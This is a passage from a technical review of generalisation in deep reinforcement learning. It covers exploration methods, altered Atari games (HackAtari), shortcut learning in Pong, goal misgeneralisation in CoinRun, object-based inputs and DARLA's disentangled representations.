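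Garcin and colleagues also give an upper bound on the generalisation gap. If |L| is the number of training levels, I is the information that the policy's representation carries about the level, and every expected return lies between −D/2 and D/2, then

gap ≤ √(2D²I / |L|).

The formula reflects both influences seen in the experiments, since the bound falls with more levels and with less information about each one. But it cannot be taken literally if I means how well the representation identifies the current training level. With only one training level, there is nothing to identify, so I would be zero. The formula would then rule out any gap, even for a policy that had memorised that level. The measured quantity is better treated as a symptom of memorisation, because a low value does not guarantee that the policy has not memorised its training levels.

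Value information can sometimes help a policy generalise. Phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO, trains the policy's encoder to predict value, and it generalises better than PPO. Garcin and colleagues found that this training helps only when each update uses a large and varied batch of experience. They suggest that such batches favour information about value that holds across levels. Variety therefore matters within each update as well as across training.

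### Exploration and the variety within each level

A separate critic can still influence the policy's encoder through the data the policy collects. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic's estimates steer the policy towards different experiences, which changes the information in the policy's observations. The number of training levels is therefore an incomplete measure of variety, because two agents trained on the same 200 levels may see very different parts of them.

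Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that quickly finds a good route through a level has little reason to explore the rest. The unvisited places may not matter for that level, but the agent may meet similar ones on the best route through a new level. Their method, EDE, uses disagreement among several estimates of return to find situations the agent hasn't learned about, and directs exploration there. Parallel copies of the agent explore to different degrees, so exploration continues throughout training. EDE significantly outperformed simpler exploration strategies on Procgen and on Crafter, a survival game with generated worlds.

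Exploration can also raise test scores by helping an agent master its training levels, so better scores alone do not confirm the explanation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both effects. Separating them would require comparing agents with equal training returns but different coverage of their levels.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) gives a related reason why wider coverage might help. States that the best policy would never visit still give the network more examples of how the same rules look in different circumstances, much as altered copies of an image do. *Explore-Go* (2024) applies this idea by starting training episodes with pure exploration, so the agent begins its real task from a wider range of places. On Procgen, a separate agent explored for up to 200 steps first, but the paper speculates that this agent did not explore very well. Procgen is therefore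 a poor test of how much the method could achieve.

Extra exploration gives limited protection against input shift. The policy sees more of what the generator can produce, but it still sees no colours, textures or camera angles that the generator can't produce.

Exploration can also help during the test, as we would expect from the hedging argument. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports that the behaviour of agents trained to visit as wide a range of states as possible generalised to unseen levels much better than that of agents trained for reward. Exploring does not complete a level on its own, but combining it with ordinary PPO improved on the best previous results in several Procgen games where earlier methods had failed.

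## Does a failure reveal a shortcut, or only a harder task?

A policy may score lower in a changed game because it learned the wrong rule. But the changed game may instead be harder, so that even a policy with the right rule would lose points. Or the new images may be so unlike the training images that training never determined how the policy should respond to them. For example, a screen of random pixels would ruin any policy's score without revealing anything about what the policy had learned.

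Researchers can show that a changed task is no harder by training an agent in the target domain, but that takes a full training run for every change. Testing the policy on an easier version of the game takes less computation. If researchers remove an obstacle and keep the scoring rules, a policy that follows the right rule should do at least as well as before, so added difficulty cannot explain a lower score. The drop may still come from a wrong rule or an undetermined response, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

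### Editing the memory of Atari games

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of altered Atari games for tests of this kind. The standard Atari benchmark does not openly provide the games' source code, so they changed the games by overwriting memory cells while a game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten cells hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move, and writing the same number into all of those makes the cars travel in line.

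Some changes take more work to program. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, and overwriting one of them has no effect because the game restores it at the next step. To make a "lazy" opponent, the program compares the ball's successive positions to tell which way it is moving, and holds the opponent's paddle where it last hit the ball while the ball travels towards the agent.

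Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, using frozen policies on altered versions of 17 games. The paper gives the number of versions as both 30 and 32, and its table of scores lists 32. Six algorithms learned from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA (the full training algorithm, not just the network design of the same name). The policies were trained on the original games, for 200 million frames unless the paper notes otherwise. Each algorithm then played 30 episodes of every version, spread over three seeds.

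### Fifteen games, played by agents and people

To check whether the altered versions really are easier, Delfosse and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one alteration each. Every participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for a score and then played the altered version, for 15 minutes each. High scores in both earned a bonus of up to £3. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis kept either 128 or 134, about nine per game. The paper gives both figures, and no revision had reconciled them by January 2026.

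To compare games with different scoring, they calculated the percentage change in each player's margin over random actions, using a separate random score for each version of the game. A change of −100% means the player scores the same as random actions. For example, IMPALA scored 303 in Breakout and 76 after the paddle and ball turned red. Random actions score about 1 in both versions, so the change is −75%.

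IMPALA lost over half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, while people improved on 13. People did worse only on Bank Heist, where police cars replaced two of the banks, and Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed.

Nine of IMPALA's ten losses are clear from the scores. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where the loss depends on how the change is calculated. With only the top two pins in play, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but the score of random actions rose from 63 to 90. IMPALA did worse than random in both versions, and the wider gap between IMPALA and random counts as a loss of 57%.

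The human results are also less certain than a count of 13 of 15 would imply. The 95% intervals for the original and altered scores overlap in all but six games: Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest. In Space Invaders, the average rose from 238 to 287, but the intervals run from 148 to 338 and from 175 to 436. Everyone also played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and no comparison group played the original twice, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. These problems hardly matter for the large gains. In Kangaroo, people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431 when the dangers were removed, and in River Raid they rose from 2,407 to 13,223 when the game limited when players could shoot.

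The human participants were beginners, so a policy could lose most of its score and still beat them. IMPALA, for example, scored 76 in the recoloured Breakout, about seven times the human average of 10.

### Changes of colour

Only some of the alterations are strict input shifts, which change the picture but not the game. The table shows results for three of the algorithms on the clearest of these shifts and on two versions of Space Invaders that move the player's shields slightly to the right.

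| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Random actions, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 1 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 1 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 0 |
| River Raid, new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 1,476 |
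| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | 118 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 126 |

In Boxing, every algorithm lost all its skill when one figure changed colour. In River Raid, the new colours made the policies do worse than random actions. Moving the shields is a less clean test because they block shots, so the move slightly changes which shots get through. But a three-pixel shift can hardly explain why DQN lost about 90% of its score while PPO lost under 20%.

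Breakout is the most informative of these games. Recolouring the whole wall of bricks did not lower PPO's score, but recolouring two small objects cut it to 1% of its original value. Brick colour has no bearing on where the paddle should go, and PPO's policy seems to have ignored it. The ball does matter, and the policy apparently responded to it but could recognise it only by its usual shade. This differs from relying on an irrelevant object, although both faults are shortcuts and produce the same fall in score.

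PPO trained on greyscale images, so a change of colour reached it only as a change of brightness, while people saw the games in colour. A red ball that stands out to a person might be faint in grey. IMPALA's remaining 76 points suggest that a network could still detect the ball, but without agents trained on the recoloured game we do not know the highest achievable score. Delfosse and colleagues did train agents on a recoloured game for Freeway, in their 2024 experiments. PPO trained for 10 million frames on the original game scored 24.6 when tested with cars of a single colour. PPO trained on the recoloured version scored 32.7, so the recoloured game was no harder and the loss came from the policy.

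A change that looks cosmetic may also alter the game itself. Replacing Asterix with Obelix raised IMPALA's score from 3,543 to 240,218, but it also raised the score from random actions from 219 to 2,063, so the new character evidently changes how many points are available.

### Changes of gameplay

Most of the dramatic results come from versions that change what happens in the game, so they are weaker evidence about input shift. They also show the limits of inferring a shortcut from failure on an easier version.

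No single wrong rule about traffic explains how the policies scored in two versions of Freeway with stopped cars. In the first, where all the cars stand still, DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored 0 and PPO fell from 31 to 8, but IMPALA scored 35 and people doubled their score to 36. In the second, where the cars stop at the edge, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA only 11. Timing the crossing by the movement of the traffic could explain the low scores in the first version, but not IMPALA's 35 there or PPO's 39 in the second. The scores look more like the result of responses that training left undetermined, which happen to work with one arrangement of stopped cars and fail with another.

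The 2024 paper trained PPO on the altered games as well as the originals, which shows how high PPO can score on each. The last column below gives the frozen policy's score as a fraction of that score, after subtracting the score of random actions from both.

| Altered game | PPO trained on original | PPO trained on altered game | Random actions | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars aligned | 20.4 | 29.1 | 0 | 70% |
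| Pong, lazy opponent | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 | 20% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 456 | 2,228 | 135 | 15% |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 | 14% |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

High scores were possible in the first four games, but the frozen policy missed most or some of them. People's average score fell from 0.6 to −12.8 in one-armed Boxing, so only the retrained agent's score rules out a harder task there.

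People found Kangaroo and Donkey Kong far easier without the hazards (in Donkey Kong their score rose from 7,320 to 50,000), yet PPO scored 0 even when it trained on the easier versions. In Kangaroo, a player earns points for punching monkeys as well as for rescuing the young kangaroo at the top. Without monkeys, an agent has to climb all the way up before it earns much, and random exploration seldom gets that far, so a game that is easier for people may be harder for an agent to learn. Delfosse and colleagues note that the agents had never received reward for reaching the end of the level. The score of 0 therefore reflects a behaviour that the agents never learned, and does not show that the policy misread the new picture.

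### The opponent's paddle

Pong comes closest to a demonstrated shortcut. The computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its height indicates the ball's height. A policy can return the ball by matching the height of the opponent's paddle, and no one could tell that it was doing so from its score in ordinary play.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this with a type of agent they call a SCoBot. Before it chooses an action, a SCoBot must pass its information through layers of named concepts, such as the properties of each object and the relations between objects, so a person can inspect what a decision is based on. The researchers found that the policy relied on the opponent's position, and they corrected it.

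Ordinary networks fail in the way this account predicts. They can no longer catch the ball when the opponent disappears from the screen, or when a "lazy" opponent stands still after its own shot. In the 2025 tests, scores against the lazy opponent fell from 18 to −15 for PPO, from 19 to −15 for DQN and from 19 to −18 for i-DQN. Random actions score about −21. An opponent that stands still is easier to beat, the ball looks the same, and the right action is still to meet it. PPO trained against the lazy opponent won comfortably, so a harder task cannot explain the drop.

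IMPALA's score fell only slightly, from 9 to 6, so an agent can learn Pong without relying on the shortcut. PPO used an IMPALA-style encoder and still fell to −15, so the encoder's design alone does not explain the difference. In absolute terms, people did not score much better than the failing policies, averaging −15 against the normal opponent and −12 against the lazy one.

### What saliency maps miss

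Researchers had tools for examining such policies before anyone noticed the problem. One of them, the saliency map, shows what affects an agent's decision but not how. A saliency map of a Pong agent highlights both paddles and the ball, which, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, can lead an observer to conclude that the agent has understood the game. A good player might use all three, watching the ball to meet it and the opponent's paddle to aim past it, but the map looks much the same for an agent that copies the opponent.

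The map helped with Sonic's scoreboard because no sound strategy needs a scoreboard, so its presence on the map was suspicious. A map is much less useful when the misleading cue is an object that a good policy might also use.

Even the direction of the influence can be unclear. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed maps for the critic of a CoinRun agent and found that lethal buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimated return. They ignored the sign of each effect and used only its strength. From that they could say that the wall at the end of a level seemed to matter more than the coin, but they had to change the game to find out whether the coin was irrelevant.

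### The coin in the wrong place

Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end. That is far more levels than it takes to prevent memorisation in this game. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

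They call this goal misgeneralisation and contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. "Goal" here describes the pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about intentions. The distinction helps in working out what a failure shows, because a policy producing arbitrary actions would be unlikely to cross a whole level of pits and enemies. The level had not become too hard for the agent, since it kept its skill, and its behaviour followed a rule, since it reached the same place every time.

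Success rates alone can hide a shortcut. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the test and found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have run into it 55.50% of the time, so nearly all of the apparent success came from coins that lay in the way. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar comparison with an invisible coin, and their agents also did slightly better than the baseline.

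Several rules could make the agent run to the right. In another test, the researchers made the end wall permeable to see whether the agent was heading for it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going. The critic's estimate of future return, however, peaked just before the wall in this test. Over 950 images, the estimate was highest at the end of the level and did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and the actor did not follow the critic's.

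Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal criterion. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in the changed environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first sum, over possible reward functions R, gives the probability of the path if the agent were pursuing one of them. The second, over fixed reaction rules d such as "turn left at a wall", gives its probability if the agent were following one of those. In both, η is the probability assigned to each candidate beforehand. If the agent earns little reward but p_agt is larger than p_dev, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

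They tried this on paths constructed by hand in a 20-by-20 grid. The criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading straight to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for a game like CoinRun, researchers still have to judge by watching what the agent does and by running tests like the permeable wall.

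A little variety of the right kind in training can remove most of the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over only the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer a perfect guide.

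### Changing one element of a state

Moving the coin is a single change chosen to expose a suspected rule. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe a more systematic method in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which the player earns points by travelling along every line of a grid while avoiding five enemies. Their version lets an experimenter add or remove one object, or change one of its properties, without changing anything else.

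In their main example, they filled in a single line segment before play began. This left the agent slightly less to do to finish the level, yet its reward fell roughly tenfold. The position was plausible and nobody had selected it for its effect, unlike in an adversarial attack, where a program searches for the pixel changes that do the most damage.

The method sorts states by whether and how an agent could reach them. The trained policy normally visits on-policy states. It could reach off-policy states by acting differently, for example after a few random moves, or by taking over partway through a game played by a person or another agent. Unreachable states are valid, but no sequence of actions can produce them from the usual start. An example is a game that starts with a line already filled in. Witty and colleagues regard unreachable states as the real test of generalisation, because an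 evaluator can be sure that training never included them.

They also take two steps to keep difficulty out of the result. They train benchmark agents on each altered condition, which gives a ceiling, and they measure the error in the agent's own forecast,

value estimate error = v̂(s) − v(s),

where v̂(s) is the return the network predicts from state s and v(s) is what it then earns. If a position is hopeless and the network predicts a return of zero, the error is zero and the low score is no sign of misjudgement. If it predicts 300 and earns 30, the error is 270, and the network has misread its situation. A small error does not prove that the policy is sound, though, because a network might correctly predict that it will play badly in a position where good play would succeed.

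### Is the policy at fault?

People who play Atari already know from experience that a ball is still a ball when it turns red and that a road with no moving traffic is safe to cross. Participants in the 2025 study also read a description of their game's objective, scoring and controls before playing, which no agent received. Comparing people with agents therefore cannot show that pixels and reward contain enough information for an agent to learn what people know. Delfosse and colleagues accept much of this in the earlier paper, where they suggest giving agents outside knowledge through planning modules or language models. The objection damages a claim about intelligence, such as the one in the later paper's title, more than it damages the argument about difficulty. That argument requires only some evidence that the altered game is not harder, and retraining an agent can provide such evidence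 without any human knowledge.

A second objection is that using the wrong cue is not the agent's failure if its training never indicated which cue was right. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour had been as good a guide as shape during training, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues agree that the training data leave the choice open, and conclude that failures are unavoidable unless the algorithm's built-in preferences happen to match the designer's. They propose supplying the missing information, usually through more varied training.

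This defence applies less well to CoinRun and Pong, because the test uses the same reward function as training and the agent scores badly on it. By that standard the policy makes errors, even though it made none on the data it learned from.

The last objection is that a policy can be optimal in every situation it could meet in training, while its behaviour anywhere else is undefined. Witty and colleagues describe a small grid world in which an agent stores a separate value for every position. With enough exploration, the values for all reachable positions become exact, but those for unreachable positions keep their initial values. A poor result from an unreachable start therefore shows only that training never updated the value there.

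They instead take the example to show that high scores on reachable states are not evidence that a network has generalised, since a lookup table could be perfect on all of them. They limit evaluators to altered states that are valid positions of the same game, which excludes random pixels. They also cite earlier work in which agents given a suitable representation coped with similar changes, which suggests that it is reasonable to expect this of an agent. When they wrote, deep networks trained on pixels had not managed it.

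### Objects instead of pixels

If a policy fails because it recognises a ball by its shade, one remedy is to remove the shade from its input. Delfosse and colleagues tested several PPO agents that receive representations of objects instead of the raw image. The representations include a binary mask, which marks only where objects are; planes, which use a separate mask for each type of object; and a semantic vector, which lists each object's type, position and size from two successive frames.

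| Change | Pixels | Binary mask | Planes | Semantic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's boxer red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 2,175 → 2,175 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 |
| Boxing, starting positions swapped | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 | 97 → 37 | 87 → −35 |
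| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 |

Recolouring the games barely reduced the performance of policies given object inputs. This was inevitable, since these inputs contain no colour information, but it also confirms that the recoloured games were no harder to play. The pixel policies' collapse in Boxing, Breakout and River Raid therefore came from how they processed the image.

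The results in the lower half of the table are much worse. The semantic vector gives the exact position of the ball, yet the policy that used it fell from 19 to −20 against the lazy opponent, a bigger drop than the pixel policy's. It had learned to follow the wrong object even though its input was accurate. The policy that used planes avoided this problem, and so did the SCoBot, which went from 16 to 17, so the form of the input does influence which rule an agent learns. Swapping the boxers' starting positions hurt the policy that used binary masks most, perhaps because the two boxers look identical in a mask and are easiest to tell apart by position. In Seaquest, every object-based agent scored 0 once the enemies were gone, as PPO did with pixels.

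The more robust agents often had lower scores to begin with. In Breakout, the semantic-vector agent kept its full score of 38, but the pixel agent had started at 391. Training time may explain part of the difference, since the agents with masks and planes trained for 40 million frames and the pixel agent trained for 200 million.

*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) examines inputs like the planes more closely. The researchers place each kind of detected object in its own binary image, aligned with the original screen, so that a standard network can use the result without modification. These channels substantially improved zero-shot robustness in altered Atari games, while scores in the original games remained competitive. The researchers describe a trade-off between abstraction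 and fidelity, because an input that discards misleading detail may also discard something the policy needs. Policies given both the channels and the raw pixels were more robust and learned faster than policies given pixels alone.

All of these agents depend on a separate system to find the objects. For the semantic vector, a program can read object positions from the game's memory, so a change of colour does not affect them. A robot has no such memory, so it needs a network that finds objects in camera images. That network is exposed to the same input shift as the policy it is meant to protect.

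## Does learning to see before learning to act prevent the failure?

The object-based agents in the altered Atari games depended on a separate system to find the objects. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues proposed that a neural network could learn a comparable description of a scene from images alone, before it receives any reward. They called their agent DARLA, short for "disentangled representation learning agent". In the example of oranges and apples, training on reward merges the fruit with the room. An encoder trained without reward is under no pressure to merge them, and if its weights then stay fixed, training the policy cannot reintroduce that pressure.

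### How DARLA trains

Training begins with a large set of images and no task. In DeepMind Lab, the images came from a simple policy that avoided walls, because close-ups of walls would otherwise have dominated the data. For the Jaco robot arm, a simulated arm reached towards phantom objects in random places, so that the positions of the arm and the visible object varied independently. This produced 4 million images.

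The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a policy on its output in the source domain, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Training on reward therefore changes the policy but not the encoder's representation. Finally, they run the agent in the target domain without further training.

The encoder is one half of a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short description, and its other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from that description. In the variational version, the encoder gives each unit a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

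E[log p(x|z)] − β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here x is the image, z is the representation, and q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder produces for that image. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. The second is a penalty that measures how far the encoder's distribution is from p(z), a fixed distribution in which all units are independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1, this is the objective of an ordinary variational autoencoder.

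For a single unit, the divergence D_KL equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a divergence of zero, but it carries no information. A unit that encodes a precise value, such as μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, has a divergence of about 3.8. If β is 1, that unit improves the objective only if it raises the first term by more than 3.8. If β is 175, the value used for the Jaco arm, it must raise the first term by more than 666.

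These penalties add up across units, so storing the same fact in two units is penalised twice. Higgins and colleagues argue that this favours an efficient description with separate units for separate factors. The penalties also leave many units unused. The Jaco encoder stored information about the image in only 8 of its 32 units, and the DeepMind Lab encoder in 20.

### Why DeepMind Lab needed a different reconstruction loss

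A high β can remove information that the task needs. In DeepMind Lab, the values of β that separated the factors also made the objects disappear from the rebuilt images. An object such as a can determines the reward, but it covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

To correct this, the researchers first trained another network, a denoising autoencoder, to fill in rectangles that they had blanked out of the images. They then compared each image x with its reconstruction x̂ through this network's internal features, J, and maximised

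−E‖J(x̂) − J(x)‖² − β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

J was meant to respond to meaningful parts of the scene, so that a missing object would count as a large error even if it covered few pixels. With this loss, β was 1 for the disentangled encoder and 0.1 for the entangled encoder used for comparison. For the Jaco arm, which used the ordinary pixel loss, the values were 175 and 1. The two pairs are not comparable because the reconstruction errors are on different scales.

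### Three tests

In the DeepMind Lab test, agents had 60 seconds to collect cans and avoid hats in a pink room. They had trained with cans and hats only in green rooms. The test combined DARLA's encoder with three learning algorithms: DQN, A3C and episodic control. Episodic control stores the best return obtained for each action in each situation, then averages the returns from the most similar stored situations.

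The Jaco policies all used A3C. The simulated test used new camera positions and new object colours. Training colours came from the whole colour range except for ten small regions, which the researchers kept for the test. Training colours therefore surrounded each test colour, so this part of the test is interpolation in Kirk and colleagues' sense. The final test used the real arm.

The table gives the average reward per episode in the target domain, with the reported spread.

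| Test | Ordinary agent | DARLA | DARLA, encoder not frozen | DARLA, entangled encoder | DARLA, denoising encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, DQN | 1.86 ± 3.91 | 10.25 ± 5.46 | 13.36 ± 5.8 | 3.45 ± 4.47 | 7.83 ± 4.47 |
| Lab, A3C | 5.32 ± 3.36 | 19.7 ± 5.43 | 1.4 ± 2.16 | 15.66 ± 5.19 | 6.74 ± 2.81 |
| Lab, episodic control | −0.41 ± 4.21 | 11.41 ± 3.52 | – | 5.69 ± 3.73 | 5.59 ± 3.37 |
| Jaco, simulated | 97.64 ± 9.02 | 100.85 ± 2.92 | 86.59 ± 5.53 | 84.77 ± 4.42 | 85.15 ± 7.43 |
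| Jaco, real | 94.56 ± 3.55 | 108.2 ± 5.97 | 99.25 ± 2.3 | 59.99 ± 15.05 | 100.72 ± 4.7 |

DARLA had the highest score in every row except the first, where the version with an unfrozen encoder scored higher. Higgins and colleagues report that DARLA's scores differed significantly from those of every baseline (p < 0.01), using between 60 and 150 scores per comparison. Their DeepMind Lab training curves come from 20 random seeds. If several of the test scores came from the same trained network, they are not independent, and the differences are less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

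The paper reports a median improvement of 2.7 times across tasks and algorithms, and elsewhere gives the figure as 270.3%. That percentage matches the A3C result in DeepMind Lab, where the ordinary agent scored 5.32 and DARLA scored 19.7. The increase was 2.7 times the ordinary agent's score, so DARLA's total was 3.7 times as high.

The median combines very different results from the two environments. On the Jaco arm, DARLA beat the ordinary agent by 3% in simulation and 14% in reality. The ordinary agent left little room for improvement in those tests, perhaps because its training varied the camera, the table and the object's colour between episodes. DeepMind Lab was the only environment where the ordinary agents did badly enough for a better encoder to make a large difference.

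DARLA made agents more robust, but they performed worse in the source domain. In DeepMind Lab, DQN and A3C agents with frozen encoders scored about 20% lower in training than agents whose encoders could adapt to the task.

### What the controls establish

Extra training images alone cannot explain DARLA's advantage. Its encoder trained on more images than the ordinary agent's did, but the entangled and denoising encoders trained on the same images as DARLA's, also stayed frozen, and did worse in every test. UNREAL, an A3C agent that learns several additional prediction tasks from its own experience, averaged 4.13 in DeepMind Lab, no better than plain A3C.

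The benefit of the disentangled encoder depended on the algorithm. With A3C in DeepMind Lab, the entangled encoder raised the score from 5.32 to 15.66, which is 72% of DARLA's full gain. With DQN, it provided only 19% of the gain. On the real arm, the entangled encoder did much worse than no pre-training.

DARLA's advantage could also come from discarding information rather than from separating factors. The disentangled encoders were trained with a higher β than the entangled ones, and a higher β does both. The entangled encoders used all 32 of their units, while DARLA's used 8 or 20. A policy head that receives less irrelevant detail has fewer misleading cues to learn from, whether or not each remaining unit tracks one factor. Distinguishing the two effects would require encoders that retain the same amount of information but differ in how they arrange it.

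To test the link with disentanglement more directly, Higgins and colleagues trained encoders with many values of β and scored each one. They fitted a linear classifier to identify the room and the object from the encoder's representation, using only some room-object combinations, and then tested it on the rest. Across the encoders, this score had a correlation of 0.6 with the episodic-control agent's reward in the pink room. The score agreed well with the researchers' visual inspection of the encoders, but it is itself a small transfer test. The correlation therefore shows that encoders that let a simple classifier handle new combinations also tend to let a policy handle them, but it is weaker evidence that this happens because each unit represents one factor.

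Unfreezing the encoder while the policy trained had opposite effects on two algorithms. A3C's score in DeepMind Lab fell from 19.7 to 1.4, lower than the ordinary agent's, and its scores on both Jaco tests fell too. DQN's score rose from 10.25 to 13.36. The researchers conclude that A3C's encoder overfitted to the source once unfrozen, despite its good starting point. They call the DQN result curious and leave it to future work. DQN's updates may draw on more varied images because it trains on a store of past experience, whereas A3C trains only on what its current policy has just encountered, but the researchers did not test this explanation in the paper.

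### In what sense the encoder had no target data

Higgins and colleagues describe DARLA as robust "even with no access to the target domain". In DeepMind Lab, this is true only in a narrow sense, because the encoder had already trained on every type of object in every room. The researchers considered this necessary for learning that rooms and objects vary independently. The exact target scene, with cans and hats together in a pink room, was still new because the pre-training scenes grouped objects differently.

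The result shows that a policy can carry a rule over to a combination of factors that its encoder already represents well, but not that the encoder can represent a combination missing from its own training data. Anyone using this method would have to know in advance which factors might recombine, and collect images in which they do.

The Jaco tests are stricter because the encoder trained only on simulated images with the same range of variation as the source domain. The withheld colours, the new camera positions and the real world were all new to it. DARLA also gained least over the ordinary agent in these tests. Its large gains all came from the environment where pre-training had covered the elements of the target domain.

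### Whether images alone can reveal the factors

DARLA depends on a network discovering the factors of a scene from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

A case with two factors shows why. Let z₁ stand for wall colour and z₂ for object size, and suppose that both are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Now define two new variables:

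u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that receives them can recover z₁ and z₂ and then draw the same images with the same probabilities. But u₁ and u₂ each mix the two factors, so changing only the wall colour changes both. No one could tell from the images, however many there were, which pair contains the real factors. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density.

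Locatello and colleagues point out that disentangling could still work in practice despite the theorem, because real scenes have structure that a network's design may happen to suit. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

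Picking a good model was also difficult. The researchers chose settings using one measure on one set of images, then tested them using a different measure on different images. These settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 54.9% of the time. None of the scores they could compute without labels reliably identified the disentangled models. The extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), emphasises that the measures can also conflict.

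DARLA avoided this problem with human help. Higgins and colleagues chose β by changing one unit at a time, decoding the result and checking whether a single recognisable property of the scene had changed. This is a form of supervision, although it requires no labels on the training images. It works if a person can recognise the relevant factors, which is easier in a room with four types of object than on a busy street.

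Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement helps with later tasks. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably mean that a classifier needed fewer examples to learn the true factors. They mention DARLA among several successful applications and write that it is unclear whether these methods worked because of disentanglement. Their own evidence on this point is indirect, because the later task was to identify factors in images from the same distribution and did not involve a policy.

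### 11,520 policies on a robot finger

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, where "OOD" (out of distribution) means unlike the training data. They trained 240 encoders on simulated images of a three-jointed robot finger and a cube. Half were β-VAEs, and the other half used weak supervision, which encourages disentanglement and gets around the impossibility result. The encoders ranged from poorly to almost perfectly disentangled.

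The researchers froze each encoder and used SAC to train policies on top of it for two tasks, reaching the cube and pushing it to a goal. Each policy also received the finger's joint angles and speeds directly, so it needed the encoder mainly to locate the cube. The researchers used several random seeds per encoder and repeated every run with a penalty on the weights of the policy's first layer, training 11,520 policies in total.

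The encoders trained on cubes of eight colours, and the policies trained on only four of them. The researchers then tested each policy separately on the other four colours, which were new only to the policy, and on colours that were new to both the policy and the encoder. DARLA's tests had mixed these two kinds of novelty.

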